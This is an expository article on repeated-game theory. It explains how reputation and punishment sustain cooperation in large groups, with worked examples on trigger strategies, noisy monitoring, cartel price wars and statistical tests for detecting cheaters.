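# Cooperation by reputation and punishment in large groups: how close it can come to the first-best payoff

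## What is the first-best payoff, and why would self-interested players come near it?

A community can keep its members cooperating without courts or police if each member expects the others to notice cheating and respond by withdrawing their help or warning whoever deals with the cheat next. Game theorists study this as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice each period and can base their behaviour on what happened before. The benchmark is the first-best payoff, the highest average payoff the group could get if everyone did as told. How much of it self-interested people can secure depends on how patient they are, what they can observe and how often they make mistakes. Group size matters through its effect on these factors.

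In *Of the origin of government*, a chapter of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), the Scottish philosopher David Hume doubted that large groups could cooperate on their own. Two neighbours who own a meadow in common can agree to drain it, he argued, because each easily knows the other's mind and sees that the project will stop if he fails to do his part. Hume thought agreement among a thousand owners "very difficult, and indeed impossible". They would struggle to settle on so complicated a plan, and even with a plan, each would look for a pretext to leave the trouble and expense to the others. His remedy was government, because magistrates can form a plan without consulting anyone and have no interest in its failure. Game theorists use repeated games to study whether the owners could resist the temptation to leave the work to others without magistrates.

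### The stage game

The standard model of that temptation is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and the table shows the payoff for the player who picks the row.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | −ℓ |
| **Defect** | 1 + g | 0 |

The extra gain from cheating a cooperator is g > 0, and the loss of the player who is cheated is ℓ > 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, because 1 + g > 1 and 0 > −ℓ. Two self-interested players who meet once therefore both defect and get 0 each, although they would get 1 each if both cooperated.

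Mutual cooperation is the best the pair can do only if g < 1 + ℓ also holds, which Wolitzky's (2022) survey, *Cooperation in Large Societies*, assumes from the start. When one player cheats the other, their joint payoff is 1 + g − ℓ, and the condition keeps this below the 2 they earn by cooperating. If g were greater than 1 + ℓ, they would do better by taking turns cheating each other. With g = 3 and ℓ = 1, for instance, taking turns earns each player 1.5 on average, compared with 1 from cooperating, so everyone cooperating would no longer be the first best.

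The same four numbers also give the payoffs in a population of any size N. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) let each player's payoff depend on the fraction c of the other N − 1 players who cooperate. A cooperator earns c − (1 − c)ℓ and a defector earns c(1 + g). This is the player's average payoff from playing the two-person game against everyone else. No pair can earn more than 2 in total, so no population can average more than 1 per player. The first-best payoff is therefore 1, reached when all N players cooperate.

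### Repetition and the threat of reversion

Hume traced disorder in society to people's readiness to "prefer whatever is present to the distant and remote". Repeated games express that preference as a number, the discount factor δ, which lies between 0 and 1 and gives the weight a player puts on next period's payoff relative to this one's. A player whose payoffs are u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on has the average payoff

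(1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …).

The factor 1 − δ puts the total back on the scale of a single period, so a player who earns 1 in every period has an average payoff of 1. A high δ can reflect patience, a relationship that is unlikely to end, or rounds that follow one another quickly, so that little time passes between payoffs. Bowles and Gintis (2007), in *Cooperation*, combine the first two by multiplying a factor for time preference by the probability of another round, and the product serves as δ.

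A strategy in the repeated game specifies a choice after every possible history. A set of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. It is a subgame perfect equilibrium if this also holds from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches when everyone follows their strategy. This stricter condition matters because cooperation depends on threats, and a threat should not deter anyone if the punishers would rather not carry it out. Defection by everyone in every period is always an equilibrium in both senses, so the question is whether a cooperative equilibrium also exists.

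Consider the simplest threat, permanent reversion: everyone cooperates as long as nobody has ever defected, and after any defection everyone defects for ever. A player who conforms earns an average payoff of 1. A player who defects today gets 1 + g once and 0 in all later periods, which averages to (1 − δ)(1 + g). Conforming is at least as good when 1 ≥ (1 − δ)(1 + g), and rearranging gives

g ≤ δ/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

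With g = 1, cheating doubles a player's payoff for one period, and cooperation requires δ to be at least 1/2. With g = 4, δ must be at least 0.8. The threat to defect is also credible, because a player who keeps cooperating once everyone else defects earns −ℓ instead of 0. The minimum δ does not depend on ℓ.

No other punishment can lower this threshold. A player can guarantee a payoff of at least 0 in every period by defecting, so the others cannot push the value of anyone's future below 0, and permanent reversion to defection already puts it there. The change at the threshold is abrupt. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives an example of a prisoner's dilemma in which constant defection is the only equilibrium for every δ below 1/2, and permanent cooperation becomes an equilibrium at exactly 1/2. The players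 then get the full cooperative payoff, since nobody ever has to carry out the punishment.

The argument needs an open-ended future. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody has a reason to cooperate in it, so a threat made in the round before is empty, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin found that cooperation is still possible in a finite game if each player has a small probability of being someone who always follows the reversion strategy. If the game is long enough, it then has an equilibrium whose average payoff is as close to the cooperative one as desired.

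### The folk theorem, and where N went

The reversion argument applies well beyond the prisoner's dilemma. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used it to show that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than some equilibrium of the one-shot game. Call a payoff individually rational if it exceeds the lowest payoff the others can hold a player to, which is 0 in the prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Maskin went further, proving that in two-player games every feasible, individually rational combination of payoffs is the outcome of some subgame perfect equilibrium once δ is close enough to 1. This is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew versions of it before anyone published a proof. It assumes perfect monitoring, meaning that every player sees all past actions.

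With three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin also assumed that the set of possible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. They needed this because of how their punishment works. After a deviation, the others hold the deviator to the minimum payoff just long enough to wipe out the gain. This may hurt the punishers too, so each receives a small bonus afterwards for going through with it, and that bonus must reach the punishers without reaching the deviator. In their counterexample, three players always receive identical payoffs, so no bonus can be aimed at anyone and the theorem fails. Sustaining the first best in the prisoner's dilemma requires neither the assumption nor the bonuses, because permanent reversion to defection suffices.

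The condition g ≤ δ/(1 − δ) does not depend on population size, because a defector in a group of N gains g for one period and then loses 1 in every later period. Wolitzky draws the same conclusion for stage games in general. If the gain from deviating stays bounded and the good outcome stays clearly better than the bad one, the required discount factor is independent of N. Cooperation can also be sustained when partners change. Dal Bó, in *Social norms, cooperation and inequality*, proved a folk theorem for a population whose members meet at random, provided everyone has perfect information. Such enforcement need not promote equality. In one of his examples, a king earns more when the whole community enforces the norm than he ever could from separate long-term relationships with his serfs.

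Group size can still move the threshold by changing the payoffs. Martínez-Martínez and Normann point out that in the usual public-goods experiments, where designers adjust each contribution's return to the size of the group, the gain from a lone defection grows with N, so larger groups need more patience. The opposite happens in other models. Pecorino (1999), in *The effect of group size on public good provision*, held the level of the public good fixed as the group grew and found that, for one common family of preferences, the critical discount parameter falls to 0 in the limit, so cooperation is feasible in a large market. When g and ℓ are held constant, neither effect arises, and group size doesn't change the threshold under perfect monitoring.

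Cooperation is possible even when players can't see everything the others do. In an example from *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026), N people learn each period only whether all of them cooperated. This signal supports cooperation for the same range of discount factors at every N, because a lone defection always changes it when everyone else cooperates. The result no longer holds if players make independent mistakes. Bowles and Gintis calculate that if each cooperator accidentally fails to contribute 5% of the time, a pair will see an apparent defection in about 10% of periods and a group of 20 in about 64%. A group of a thousand would see one in almost every period, so one more defection would almost never change the signal. The effect of group size therefore depends on what players can see, how patient they are, and how often cooperators appear to defect.

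### Limits taken in different orders

In the prisoner's dilemma with perfect monitoring, a group can get exactly the first-best payoff, 1, once δ passes a threshold. Under imperfect monitoring, a typical folk theorem shows that some equilibrium comes arbitrarily close to the first best when δ is close enough to 1. The theorem holds N and the quality of the signals fixed as δ goes to 1, so it does not show how well a given population can do at a given δ.

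An invented case makes the difficulty plain. Suppose that each period the community learns the choice of one player, drawn at random, and nothing else, and that everyone defects for ever if that player turns out to have defected. Defecting still gains g today, but it brings on the punishment only with probability 1/N, so the condition for cooperation becomes

g ≤ δ/((1 − δ)N).

Suppose g = 1. With N fixed at 1,000, cooperation becomes an equilibrium once δ reaches about 0.999, which is consistent with the folk theorem. But if δ is fixed at 0.99 and N grows, cooperation survives only up to 99 players. If δ rises towards 1 as N grows, the outcome depends on the product (1 − δ)N, which may go to zero, to infinity or to anything in between.

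Sugaya and Wolitzky observe that earlier work proved folk theorems with N fixed and δ going to 1, and impossibility results, known as anti-folk theorems, with δ fixed and N going to infinity. The anti-folk theorems apply when each player's conduct has only a faint effect on what the others observe, so that players behave almost as if there were no future. The two sets of theorems are consistent because they cover different cases, but neither covers a large population of fairly patient people. For that case, one has to ask how fast patience and information must grow with N.

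Noise is a third quantity whose limit can be taken before or after the others. Levine and Pesendorfer (1995), in *When Are Agents Negligible?*, examined a resulting paradox: a dynamic model with a finite number of players can have radically different equilibria from one with a continuum, an idealised population so large that each member is negligible. In the noiseless version of Sugaya and Wolitzky's example, a single defection sets off the alarm at every finite N, but in a continuum it leaves the aggregate unchanged. Levine and Pesendorfer showed that the paradox disappears if players observe one another with noise and the total noise does not vanish too quickly as their number grows. Removing the mistakes first and then enlarging the population therefore gives cooperation, while the reverse order can give none.

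Bowles and Gintis think the limit of perfect patience has little practical relevance. They cite a simulation of a public-goods game in which a contribution costs half of what it gives to others, which corresponds to g = 1 and a perfect-monitoring threshold of 1/2. With an effective discount factor of 0.96 and an error rate of 4%, fewer than half the members contributed in groups of four, and fewer than 20% in groups of six. The simulation covers only the strategies its designers included, so it cannot rule out a better equilibrium. But it does show that a discount factor far above that threshold doesn't guarantee much cooperation.

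### Who picks the good equilibrium?

Bowles and Gintis raise a counterpart to Hume's other difficulty, that a thousand people cannot easily settle on a plan. They object that the folk theorem proves only that cooperative equilibria exist. These include both full cooperation and outcomes barely better than universal defection, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one rather than another. Bowles and Gintis also say that nobody has shown the cooperative equilibria to be stable when people learn and adjust by trial and error, and they doubt that anybody could.

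The strength of this objection grows with N even when the incentive condition does not. Take g = ℓ = 1 and imagine a player who must choose between the reversion strategy and constant defection, believing that each of the others independently picks reversion with probability p. Choosing reversion costs 1 in the first period, whatever the others do, and gains a future worth 1 per period only if all N − 1 of them have picked it too. It pays when

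p^(N−1) ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

At δ = 0.9, a player with one partner needs to be only 11% confident that the partner will cooperate in order to cooperate too. In a group of nine, the player must be 76% confident in each of the others, and in a group of a thousand, 99.8%. At δ = 1/2, which only just meets the incentive threshold, the player must be certain that all the others will cooperate.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann tested this separation in laboratory groups of two, three, four, six and nine, with payoffs set so that the minimum discount factor for cooperation was the same at every size. Participants could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment of a game that lasted 60 seconds on average and ended at random. Cooperation fell as groups grew. Because the incentive condition had not changed, Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the fall to the greater risk of cooperating when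 more people might not. In the experiments in the working paper *Coordination and Cooperation*, subjects also played a stag hunt, a game in which two players do best if both take a risky action but either can play safe alone. Those who took the risk were significantly more likely to try cooperating in repeated games.

The usual reply is that how people come to expect cooperation is a separate problem. Incentive conditions determine whether cooperation could last among people who already expect it, and good coordination cannot rescue a group that fails them. Gintis, writing alone, proposes that a social norm can create these expectations by acting as a choreographer, a shared signal from which each player learns which part to play. Wolitzky also separates the two problems. His statement that larger groups face no greater obstacle under perfect monitoring assumes that the players coordinate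 on the desired equilibrium. He notes that research on coordination in large populations has dealt with one-shot games, and he knew of none on repeated games. The reply is sound, but it makes every threshold derived from incentives alone a minimum, since a real population may meet it comfortably and still defect.

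## How do the chance of detection and the length of punishment limit the payoff?

Permanent defection works well as a threat under perfect monitoring, but it eventually ends cooperation if honest play can look like cheating. Suppose that in 5% of the periods in which everyone cooperates, something looks like a defection, and everyone then defects forever. At δ = 0.99 the average payoff is about 0.17. It falls towards 0 as the players become more patient, because they give more weight to a future in which cooperation has ended. A group that makes mistakes therefore has to forgive. How long it waits before forgiving determines how strongly it deters cheating and how much cooperation it loses to false alarms.

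### Forgiving after T periods

In one model, two players, or a group that reacts as a unit, move between two phases. In the cooperative phase, everyone cooperates and earns 1 per period. At the end of each period in this phase, a public alarm goes off with probability f if everyone cooperated, and with a higher probability q if one player defected. After an alarm, everyone defects for T periods, earning 0 per period, and then returns to the cooperative phase.

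Let V be the average payoff of an honest player at the start of a cooperative period. The player earns 1 now. With probability 1 − f the next period is cooperative too, and with probability f cooperation comes back only after T further periods:

V = (1 − δ) + δ[(1 − f)V + fδ^T V].

Solving for V gives

V = 1/(1 + δf(1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ)).

For patient players, (1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ) is close to T, so V is close to 1/(1 + fT), the share of time the group spends cooperating. With f = 0.05, a spell of cooperation lasts 20 periods on average. If 20 periods of punishment follow each spell, V is about 0.5.

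A player who defects during the cooperative phase gains g once, which adds (1 − δ)g to the average payoff, and raises the probability of an alarm from f to q. An alarm cuts the value of the future from V to δ^T V. Cheating therefore does not pay if

δ(q − f)(1 − δ^T)V ≥ (1 − δ)g.

Checking single defections is enough, because if none raises a player's payoff, no series of defections does either. Like permanent reversion, the punishment is credible because cooperating alone during it does not end it any sooner.

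For patient players the deterrence condition becomes (q − f)T/(1 + fT) ≥ g. A longer punishment always deters more, but with diminishing returns, since a group that spends more of its time punishing has less cooperation for a cheat to lose. The shortest punishment that deters, and the payoff that goes with it, are

T = g/(q − f(1 + g)) and V = 1 − fg/(q − f).

The table lists these for g = 1 and f = 0.05. The last column gives the lowest discount factor at which the group can reach the payoff shown. At that discount factor, only permanent punishment is severe enough, but more patient players can use shorter punishments.

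| Chance that a defection sets off the alarm (q) | Shortest sufficient punishment for patient players (T) | Best payoff (V) | Lowest sufficient δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | no length is enough | 0 | none |
| 0.15 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 6.7 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 0.85 | 1.3 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| 1.00 | 1.1 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

With q = 0.25, a punishment of six periods is slightly too short. A cheat gains 1 and expects to lose only 0.92, so the players defect. A punishment of 20 periods raises the expected loss to 2, twice what is needed, and the excess length leaves the group cooperating only half the time.

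A group cannot punish for exactly 6.7 periods, but it can punish for six and use a public lottery to add a seventh with probability 2/3. Everyone has to see the result of the draw, or some would forgive while others were still punishing. Rounding up to seven periods instead lowers the payoff by only about 0.01. The loss is larger when detection is good and punishments are short. At q = 0.85, punishing for two periods instead of 1.3 lowers V from 0.94 to 0.91.

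### Why more patience does not raise the payoff

The best payoff does not depend on δ, even without the approximation for patient players. To deter a defection worth g, an alarm must reduce each player's payoff by at least g/(q − f), measured in units of one period's cooperative payoff. Honest players set off the alarm with probability f in every period, so on average they lose fg/(q − f) per period, whatever the discount factor. In the example with q = 0.25, each alarm must reduce the payoff by 5, which equals losing a payoff of 0.75 for 6.7 periods if later periods are not discounted. With δ = 0.9, the punishment must last almost 13 periods, but players still get 0.75.

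Patience determines only whether a severe enough punishment exists. Permanent defection is the most severe, and it suffices when

δ ≥ g/(g + q − f(1 + g)).

Dividing through by f gives the best payoff as V = 1 − g/(q/f − 1), so the ratio of true to false alarms, q/f, limits the payoff. If q and f both fall by half, patient players lose nothing, but they must punish for twice as long. If the ratio is no higher than 1 + g, no punishment sustains any cooperation. The first row of the table is empty because an alarm that is only twice as likely after a defection cannot deter someone who would earn twice the cooperative payoff by cheating.

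Weak detection alone does not lower the payoff of patient players. When f = 0, V is 1 for every q above zero, because punishment never happens. With g = 1, a group that detects only one defection in a hundred can still reach the first best by threatening to stop cooperating forever, if its members' discount factor is at least about 0.9901. At δ = 0.999, threatening to stop for 106 periods is enough. The invented community that learns one random member's choice per period has this kind of monitoring, with q = 1/N.

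Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, provide a check on these formulas. Their fixed partnership succeeds with probability p if both partners cooperate and always fails if either defects. A failure is the alarm, so q = 1 and f = 1 − p. Substituting these values gives

V = 1 − (1 − p)g/p and δ ≥ g/((1 + g)p),

which are exactly the payoff bound and the patience condition that they prove. With g = 1 and p = 0.95 the best payoff is 0.947, the last row of the table.

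The derivation above compared only punishments of different lengths, but their result covers every Nash equilibrium in which the partners do not randomise their own choices. In any such equilibrium both partners cooperate or both defect, because the project fails if either defects and so neither gains by cooperating alone. The only way to punish is therefore to give up cooperation that would have benefited both. The equilibrium that attains their bound replaces the fixed-length punishment with a public lottery that, after each failure, ends cooperation for ever with a small probability. With q = 0.25, f = 0.05 and δ = 0.99, that probability is 6.7% and the payoff is again 0.75. Fudenberg and Wolitzky also show that noise lowers the payoff more in a community of strangers than in a fixed pair.

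### Price wars

Economists first worked out this kind of punishment for cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that sell an identical product and agree to keep output low. Each firm sees the market price but not the others' output, and the price falls when someone overproduces but also when demand is weak. Whenever the price drops below an agreed trigger price, all the firms return for a fixed time to the output they would choose without an agreement, then restrict output again.

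In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows it, but price wars still happen whenever demand is low enough. Green and Porter considered why the firms would not ignore a low price that they know wasn't caused by cheating. If they did, a firm could overproduce in normal times without being punished, and the agreement would collapse. No firm would deviate alone, because holding back output isn't profitable once the others have started the war. This doesn't explain why the firms could not jointly agree to overlook the price drop, which would benefit them all, but a cartel that expected to do so would have nothing to deter cheating.

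Green and Porter's numerical example fits the formula for V. Prices arrive weekly, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5% of normal weeks, and a war lasts ten weeks. The cartel then has about one war a year and colludes 80% of the time, which is 1/(1 + 0.025 × 10). According to Green and Porter, these figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American railway freight cartel of the 1880s. In their model, recurrent price wars are part of how a lasting cartel works. They disagreed with the usual reading of such episodes, which treated a price war as the breakdown of a cartel and so as a reason for the authorities not to intervene.

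Porter also found that under the best agreement, firms produce somewhat more than the monopoly output in normal times and so earn less than the full monopoly profit. Each firm then has less to gain from cheating, so wars can be rarer and shorter. In the notation used here, the firms accept a payoff below 1 in the cooperative phase in exchange for a lower g.

A price can take many values, so a cartel also chooses how low the price must fall before it punishes. Suppose the players see a common signal that is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and one defection lowers its average by 1. With g = 1, an alarm set at the lowest 5% of outcomes under full cooperation catches 26% of defections and gives a best payoff of 0.76. An alarm set at the lowest 1% catches only 9%, but the ratio of true to false alarms rises from about 5 to 9, and the payoff rises to 0.88. At the lowest 0.1%,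 the payoff is 0.94. The punishments lengthen from about 6 periods to 14 and then to 61. Patience does help here, but indirectly. It makes long punishments effective, so the group can reserve them for outcomes that are very unlikely unless someone has defected.

### When the evidence comes in only two kinds

This approach is unavailable when the players learn only whether things went well or badly. *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) describes two partners who share the proceeds of a project equally. Each chooses an effort that the other cannot see. The project succeeds with a probability equal to the sum of their efforts, capped at 1, and each partner's cost of effort rises with its square.

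In the example Radner and colleagues use, the cost parameter is 2.8, and each partner would get about 0.36 if both chose the most efficient effort. In a single round, where each acts in his own interest, they get about 0.27. Radner and colleagues proved that in the repeated game the partners' average payoff cannot exceed 0.30 if they discount the future at all, however patient they are. If they do not discount it, they can reach full efficiency. The set of possible payoffs therefore jumps at perfect patience instead of changing smoothly as patience increases.

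The equilibrium that reaches 0.30 has no false alarms. Both partners work harder than is efficient, just hard enough to make success certain. A failure would therefore prove that somebody shirked, and both would return to the low effort of the single-round game forever. Nobody shirks, so this punishment never takes place, but the extra effort keeps the payoff below 0.36. If both partners worked the efficient amount instead, the project would fail in nearly 30% of periods with nobody at fault.

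*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) compares three changes that have the same effect under perfect monitoring: a lower interest rate, a shorter period during which players keep to one action, and a shorter delay before they learn what has happened. With imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate always makes more cooperation possible, but shortening the period or the delay makes less cooperation possible when the interest rate is already low.

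The best payoff depends on the length of the period, as a calculation with the formula for V shows. Suppose that partners hear only of successes, which arrive at random, on average three times a year if both work and once in two years if one shirks. A period without a success counts as an alarm. If the period is a year, an alarm is about 12 times as likely when one partner shirks as when both work, and with g = 1 the best payoff is 0.91. With half-year periods the ratio is 3.5 and the payoff 0.60. With quarterly periods the ratio drops below 2, and cooperation is impossible. The ratio falls because even partners who both work often go a short period without a success. If the news consisted of accidents that shirking makes more frequent, the ratio would hardly change with the length of the period, and shorter periods would not lower the payoff in this way.

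With q = 0.25, f = 0.05 and g = 1 again, delay raises the payoff from 0.75 to 0.875 if the players learn the results of two periods together and punish only when both went badly. A single defection raises the chance of punishment from 0.25% to 1.25%, so the punishment has to reduce a player's payoff by 100, which takes about 114 periods of lost cooperation. The expected loss from false alarms is still 0.25, but the players bear it once every two periods instead of every period. Defecting in both periods is not worthwhile either, since it raises the chance of punishment to 6.25%. This works only if the players don't learn the first result early. If they learned that the first period had gone well, they would know that no punishment could follow, and they would all defect in the second. Longer delays bring the payoff closer to 1, but the required punishment grows about twentyfold with each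 additional period.

### Moving payoff to the others

All the punishments discussed so far reduce the total payoff, because an alarm makes every player worse off, including those who did nothing wrong. Radner and colleagues explained informally why the partners in their model cannot avoid this loss. When only one side's conduct is hidden, as between an employer and an employee, the reward for a good result and the penalty for a bad one can be transfers between the two sides, which leave their total payoff unchanged. When both sides' conduct is hidden, both must be rewarded after a good result and penalized after a bad one, so the average of the two outcomes is below the best they could achieve together.

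Players can avoid losing payoff to false alarms if they have some information about who defected. Suppose that each of two players has a separate alarm, again with q = 0.25 and f = 0.05, which depends only on that player's own choices. When player 1's alarm goes off, both switch to a course of play that is worse for player 1 by 5 periods' payoff and better for player 2 by the same amount. Player 1 still expects to lose 0.2 × 5 = 1 by defecting, which offsets the gain. But a false alarm now only transfers payoff from one player to the other. Each player is as likely to benefit from the other's false alarm as to suffer from their own, so honest players break even on average.

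In the prisoner's dilemma, the players can transfer payoff from the suspect to the other player by having the suspect cooperate in some periods while the other defects. The suspect loses 1 + ℓ per period and the other gains only g, which is less, so the transfer reduces their total payoff if both start from exactly 1. The players therefore have to aim slightly below the first best, where they can transfer payoff in either direction without loss. The more patient they are, the smaller each transfer is relative to the value of the whole game, and the closer to 1 each they can aim.

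Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, turned this idea into a folk theorem for noisy public signals. Their central condition is that for any two players, no deviation by one produces the same distribution of public outcomes as a deviation by the other. This condition can hold even when players cannot tell who cheated on any particular occasion.

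A single shared alarm fails this condition because it is equally likely to go off whichever player defects. The partnership of Radner and colleagues also fails it, because success there depends only on the sum of the efforts. Songzi Du discovered that the published proof of the lemma that allows players to shift payoff in this way, without reducing the total, was wrong. The *Erratum* supplied a correct proof of the lemma as originally stated.

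When there is separate evidence about each player, patience can make up for poor detection, which it could not do when an alarm led to punishment for everyone. In *Informational Requirements for Cooperation*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022) find that the discount rate, 1 − δ, required to reach a given payoff short of the first best is proportional to a measure of how clearly the signals separate one player's deviations from another's. If that measure halves, a group with half the discount rate can still reach the same payoff.

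They also proved a limit in the other direction, which holds for any Nash equilibrium and any way of distributing the information among the players. A player's average gain from deviating can be no larger than the square root of

(δ/(1 − δ)) × detectability × variance of the player's payoff.

Detectability is a statistical measure of how much a deviation changes the signals. When each player has a separate alarm, it equals (q − f)²/(f(1 − f)), or 0.84 in the running example. With noisy monitoring, the bound requires some variance in payoffs at every δ below 1. Exact first-best play is therefore impossible, because everyone would earn 1 in every period and the variance would be zero. The required shortfall is small, however. With g = ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.99, the variance must be at least about 0.012 if the players nearly always cooperate, and lone defections in half a percent of periods would produce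 that much. Meeting the bound does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists, but the bound allows payoffs much closer to 1 than the 0.75 from the shared alarm.

Sugaya and Wolitzky also used the bound to explain the finding about short periods. Pearce and colleagues considered one signal for the whole partnership and equilibria that treat both partners alike. If each partner instead produces a separate stream of random successes, the bound does not depend on how often the partners act.

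### Testing before punishing

The folk theorem proves that good equilibria exist but does not give the players a procedure to follow. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) proposes one based on statistical tests. The players agree that each will choose actions at random with fixed probabilities, and everyone sees the actions but not the probabilities. This is a reasonable model of noise, since a cooperator who slips 5% of the time looks the same as a player who deliberately defects 5% of the time. Each player continually tests whether each of the others is keeping to the agreed probabilities. Once a test rejects this, all players switch permanently to an equilibrium of the one-shot game.

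Capitaine and colleagues require the tests to meet two conditions. First, if everyone is honest, the probability that a given player's test ever raises a false alarm over the infinite game must be at most γ/N, so the probability that anyone is ever wrongly accused is at most γ. Second, any player whose behaviour differs from the agreement by more than a small margin ε must face punishment within a finite expected time τ. When both conditions hold, each player gets at least 1 − γ times the agreed payoff, provided that δ^τ exceeds a threshold set by the agreed payoff, the punishment payoff and the most a player could get. Players therefore have to be more patient when cheats take longer to catch.

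A running score for each player keeps false alarms rare forever. Each period, the score is multiplied by the probability of the player's latest action, as estimated from their past play, and divided by the agreed probability of that action. An honest player's score has no tendency to grow, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches N/γ is at most γ/N. A cheat's score grows exponentially, so it eventually reaches that threshold.

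The threshold rises with the number of players, N. With γ = 0.05, the score must reach 40 when there are two players and 20,000 when there are a thousand. Suppose a player should defect 5% of the time but defects 25% of the time. If the others already knew the true rate, the score would reach the threshold after about 16 periods with two players and 44 with a thousand. Estimating the rate takes extra time. The published bound on the expected detection time does not contain N, but the time must grow at least with the logarithm of N, because the evidence needed to reach the threshold grows at that rate.

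Keeping false alarms rare makes the equilibrium only approximate. A player might still gain up to ε + γ by deviating, and some of that gain comes from cheating too slightly for the tests to catch. The guarantee covers only players who cheat at a constant rate. A player who behaves well for a long time and then starts to defect can escape detection for a while because of their good record, which is also why the equilibrium isn't subgame perfect.

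Capitaine and colleagues therefore offer a second version that tests each block of periods separately, without using data from earlier blocks. It deters every kind of deviation, up to a small error, and is subgame perfect except after unlikely histories. But because the blocks never end, even an honest group will, with probability 1, eventually be punished wrongly and permanently. This has little effect on the payoff because it happens late enough to matter little to players who discount the future.

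The block length that the proof shows to be sufficient also grows with the logarithm of N. With two actions and an error of 0.1, the formula requires about 1.1 million periods per block even for two players, and 1.8 million for a thousand. For two players, 1 − δ would have to be less than six billionths. These are sufficient conditions, and shorter blocks may work in practice, but the result is much closer to a proof of possibility than to a usable procedure.

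Capitaine and colleagues cite financial audits and professional athletes' biological passports as existing systems of this kind, in which sanctions follow once evidence against someone has accumulated. But an anti-doping authority suspends the athlete whose blood values look suspicious, whereas in the model the entire group stops cooperating for ever.

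## How much must be known about each player as the group grows?

A group that stops cooperating with everyone when it suspects one member loses far more from each mistake than a group that punishes only the suspect. Larger groups also make more mistakes because they have more members to suspect wrongly. How much a large group must know about each player therefore depends on whether it punishes everyone or only the suspect.

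### One alarm for everyone

Suppose each member has a separate alarm, which goes off with probability 0.05 if the member cooperated and 0.85 if the member defected. The errors are only in the alarms, so honest members always cooperate. Whenever any alarm goes off, the whole group stops cooperating for a time. The best payoff is still V = 1 − fg/(q − f), but f is now the chance that at least one alarm goes off when everyone cooperates, which is 1 − 0.95^N, and q is the chance that at least one goes off when one member defects. The difference q − f is only 0.8 × 0.95^(N−1), because the defector's alarm matters only when all the others stay silent.

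With g = 1, the best payoff is 0.94 for a single unit, 0.87 for a pair and 0.20 for a group of ten. A group of twelve cannot cooperate at all. In a group of 20, at least one alarm goes off in 64% of periods when no one cheats and in 94% when one member does. Cheating therefore less than doubles the chance of punishment, so no punishment, however long, can deter it.

The group can do better if it tolerates a few alarms and punishes only when the number in one period reaches a threshold. The table shows the results for 20 members. The last column gives the smallest sufficient value of 1/(1 − δ), which is roughly how many periods ahead the players look. For example, δ = 0.99 gives a value of 100.

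| Alarms needed before the group punishes | Chance of punishment in an honest period | Best payoff (V) | Smallest sufficient 1/(1 − δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 0 | none |
| 2 | 26% | 0.12 | 28 |
| 3 | 7.5% | 0.47 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.26% | 0.71 | 157 |
| 7 | 0.003% | 0.81 | 7,100 |
| 10 | 1 in 90 million | 0.87 | 13 million |
| 20 | 1 in 10²⁶ | 0.94 | 7 × 10²⁴ |

Requiring more alarms before punishing gives better evidence of a defection. If the group waits for all 20 alarms, punishment is 17 times as likely after a defection as without one, the same ratio as for a single player, and the payoff returns to 0.94. But a defection then affects whether the group punishes only if the alarms of all 19 honest members go off by mistake, so the threat works only on players who look more than 4 × 10^17 rounds ahead.

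Larger groups need much more patience, measured by 1/(1 − δ), before a threshold test can support any cooperation. The minimum is about 16 for 20 members, 840 for a hundred and more than 10¹⁵ for a thousand. The group of a thousand must also ignore any count below 109 alarms, although honest play produces an average of 50.

### The chance of being pivotal

This growth comes from the defector's chance of being pivotal, that is, of setting off the alarm that takes the count up to the threshold. With g = 1, the best payoff is

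V = 1 − (chance of a false alarm)/(chance of being pivotal),

so cooperation requires a defector to be pivotal more often than honest play triggers punishment. The number of alarms in an honest group varies around its average with a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95 × N), or about 6.9 for a thousand members. A defector is most likely to be pivotal when the threshold is close to the average. Even there the chance is only about 4.6% with a thousand members and 0.46% with a hundred thousand, since it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Meanwhile, honest play triggers punishment about half the time.

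Moving the threshold away from the average makes both chances smaller, but the false-alarm chance falls faster. With the threshold z standard deviations above the average, the ratio of the pivotal chance to the false-alarm chance is roughly 0.8z divided by the standard deviation. This ratio exceeds 1 only if z grows in proportion to √N, and for a thousand members z must be about 8.6. The height of a bell curve falls as exp(−z²/2), so the chance of being pivotal then shrinks exponentially with N. The largest punishment, the loss of all future cooperation, takes away about 1/(1 − δ) periods of payoff, so 1/(1 − δ) must grow exponentially with N to make up for the smaller chance of being pivotal.

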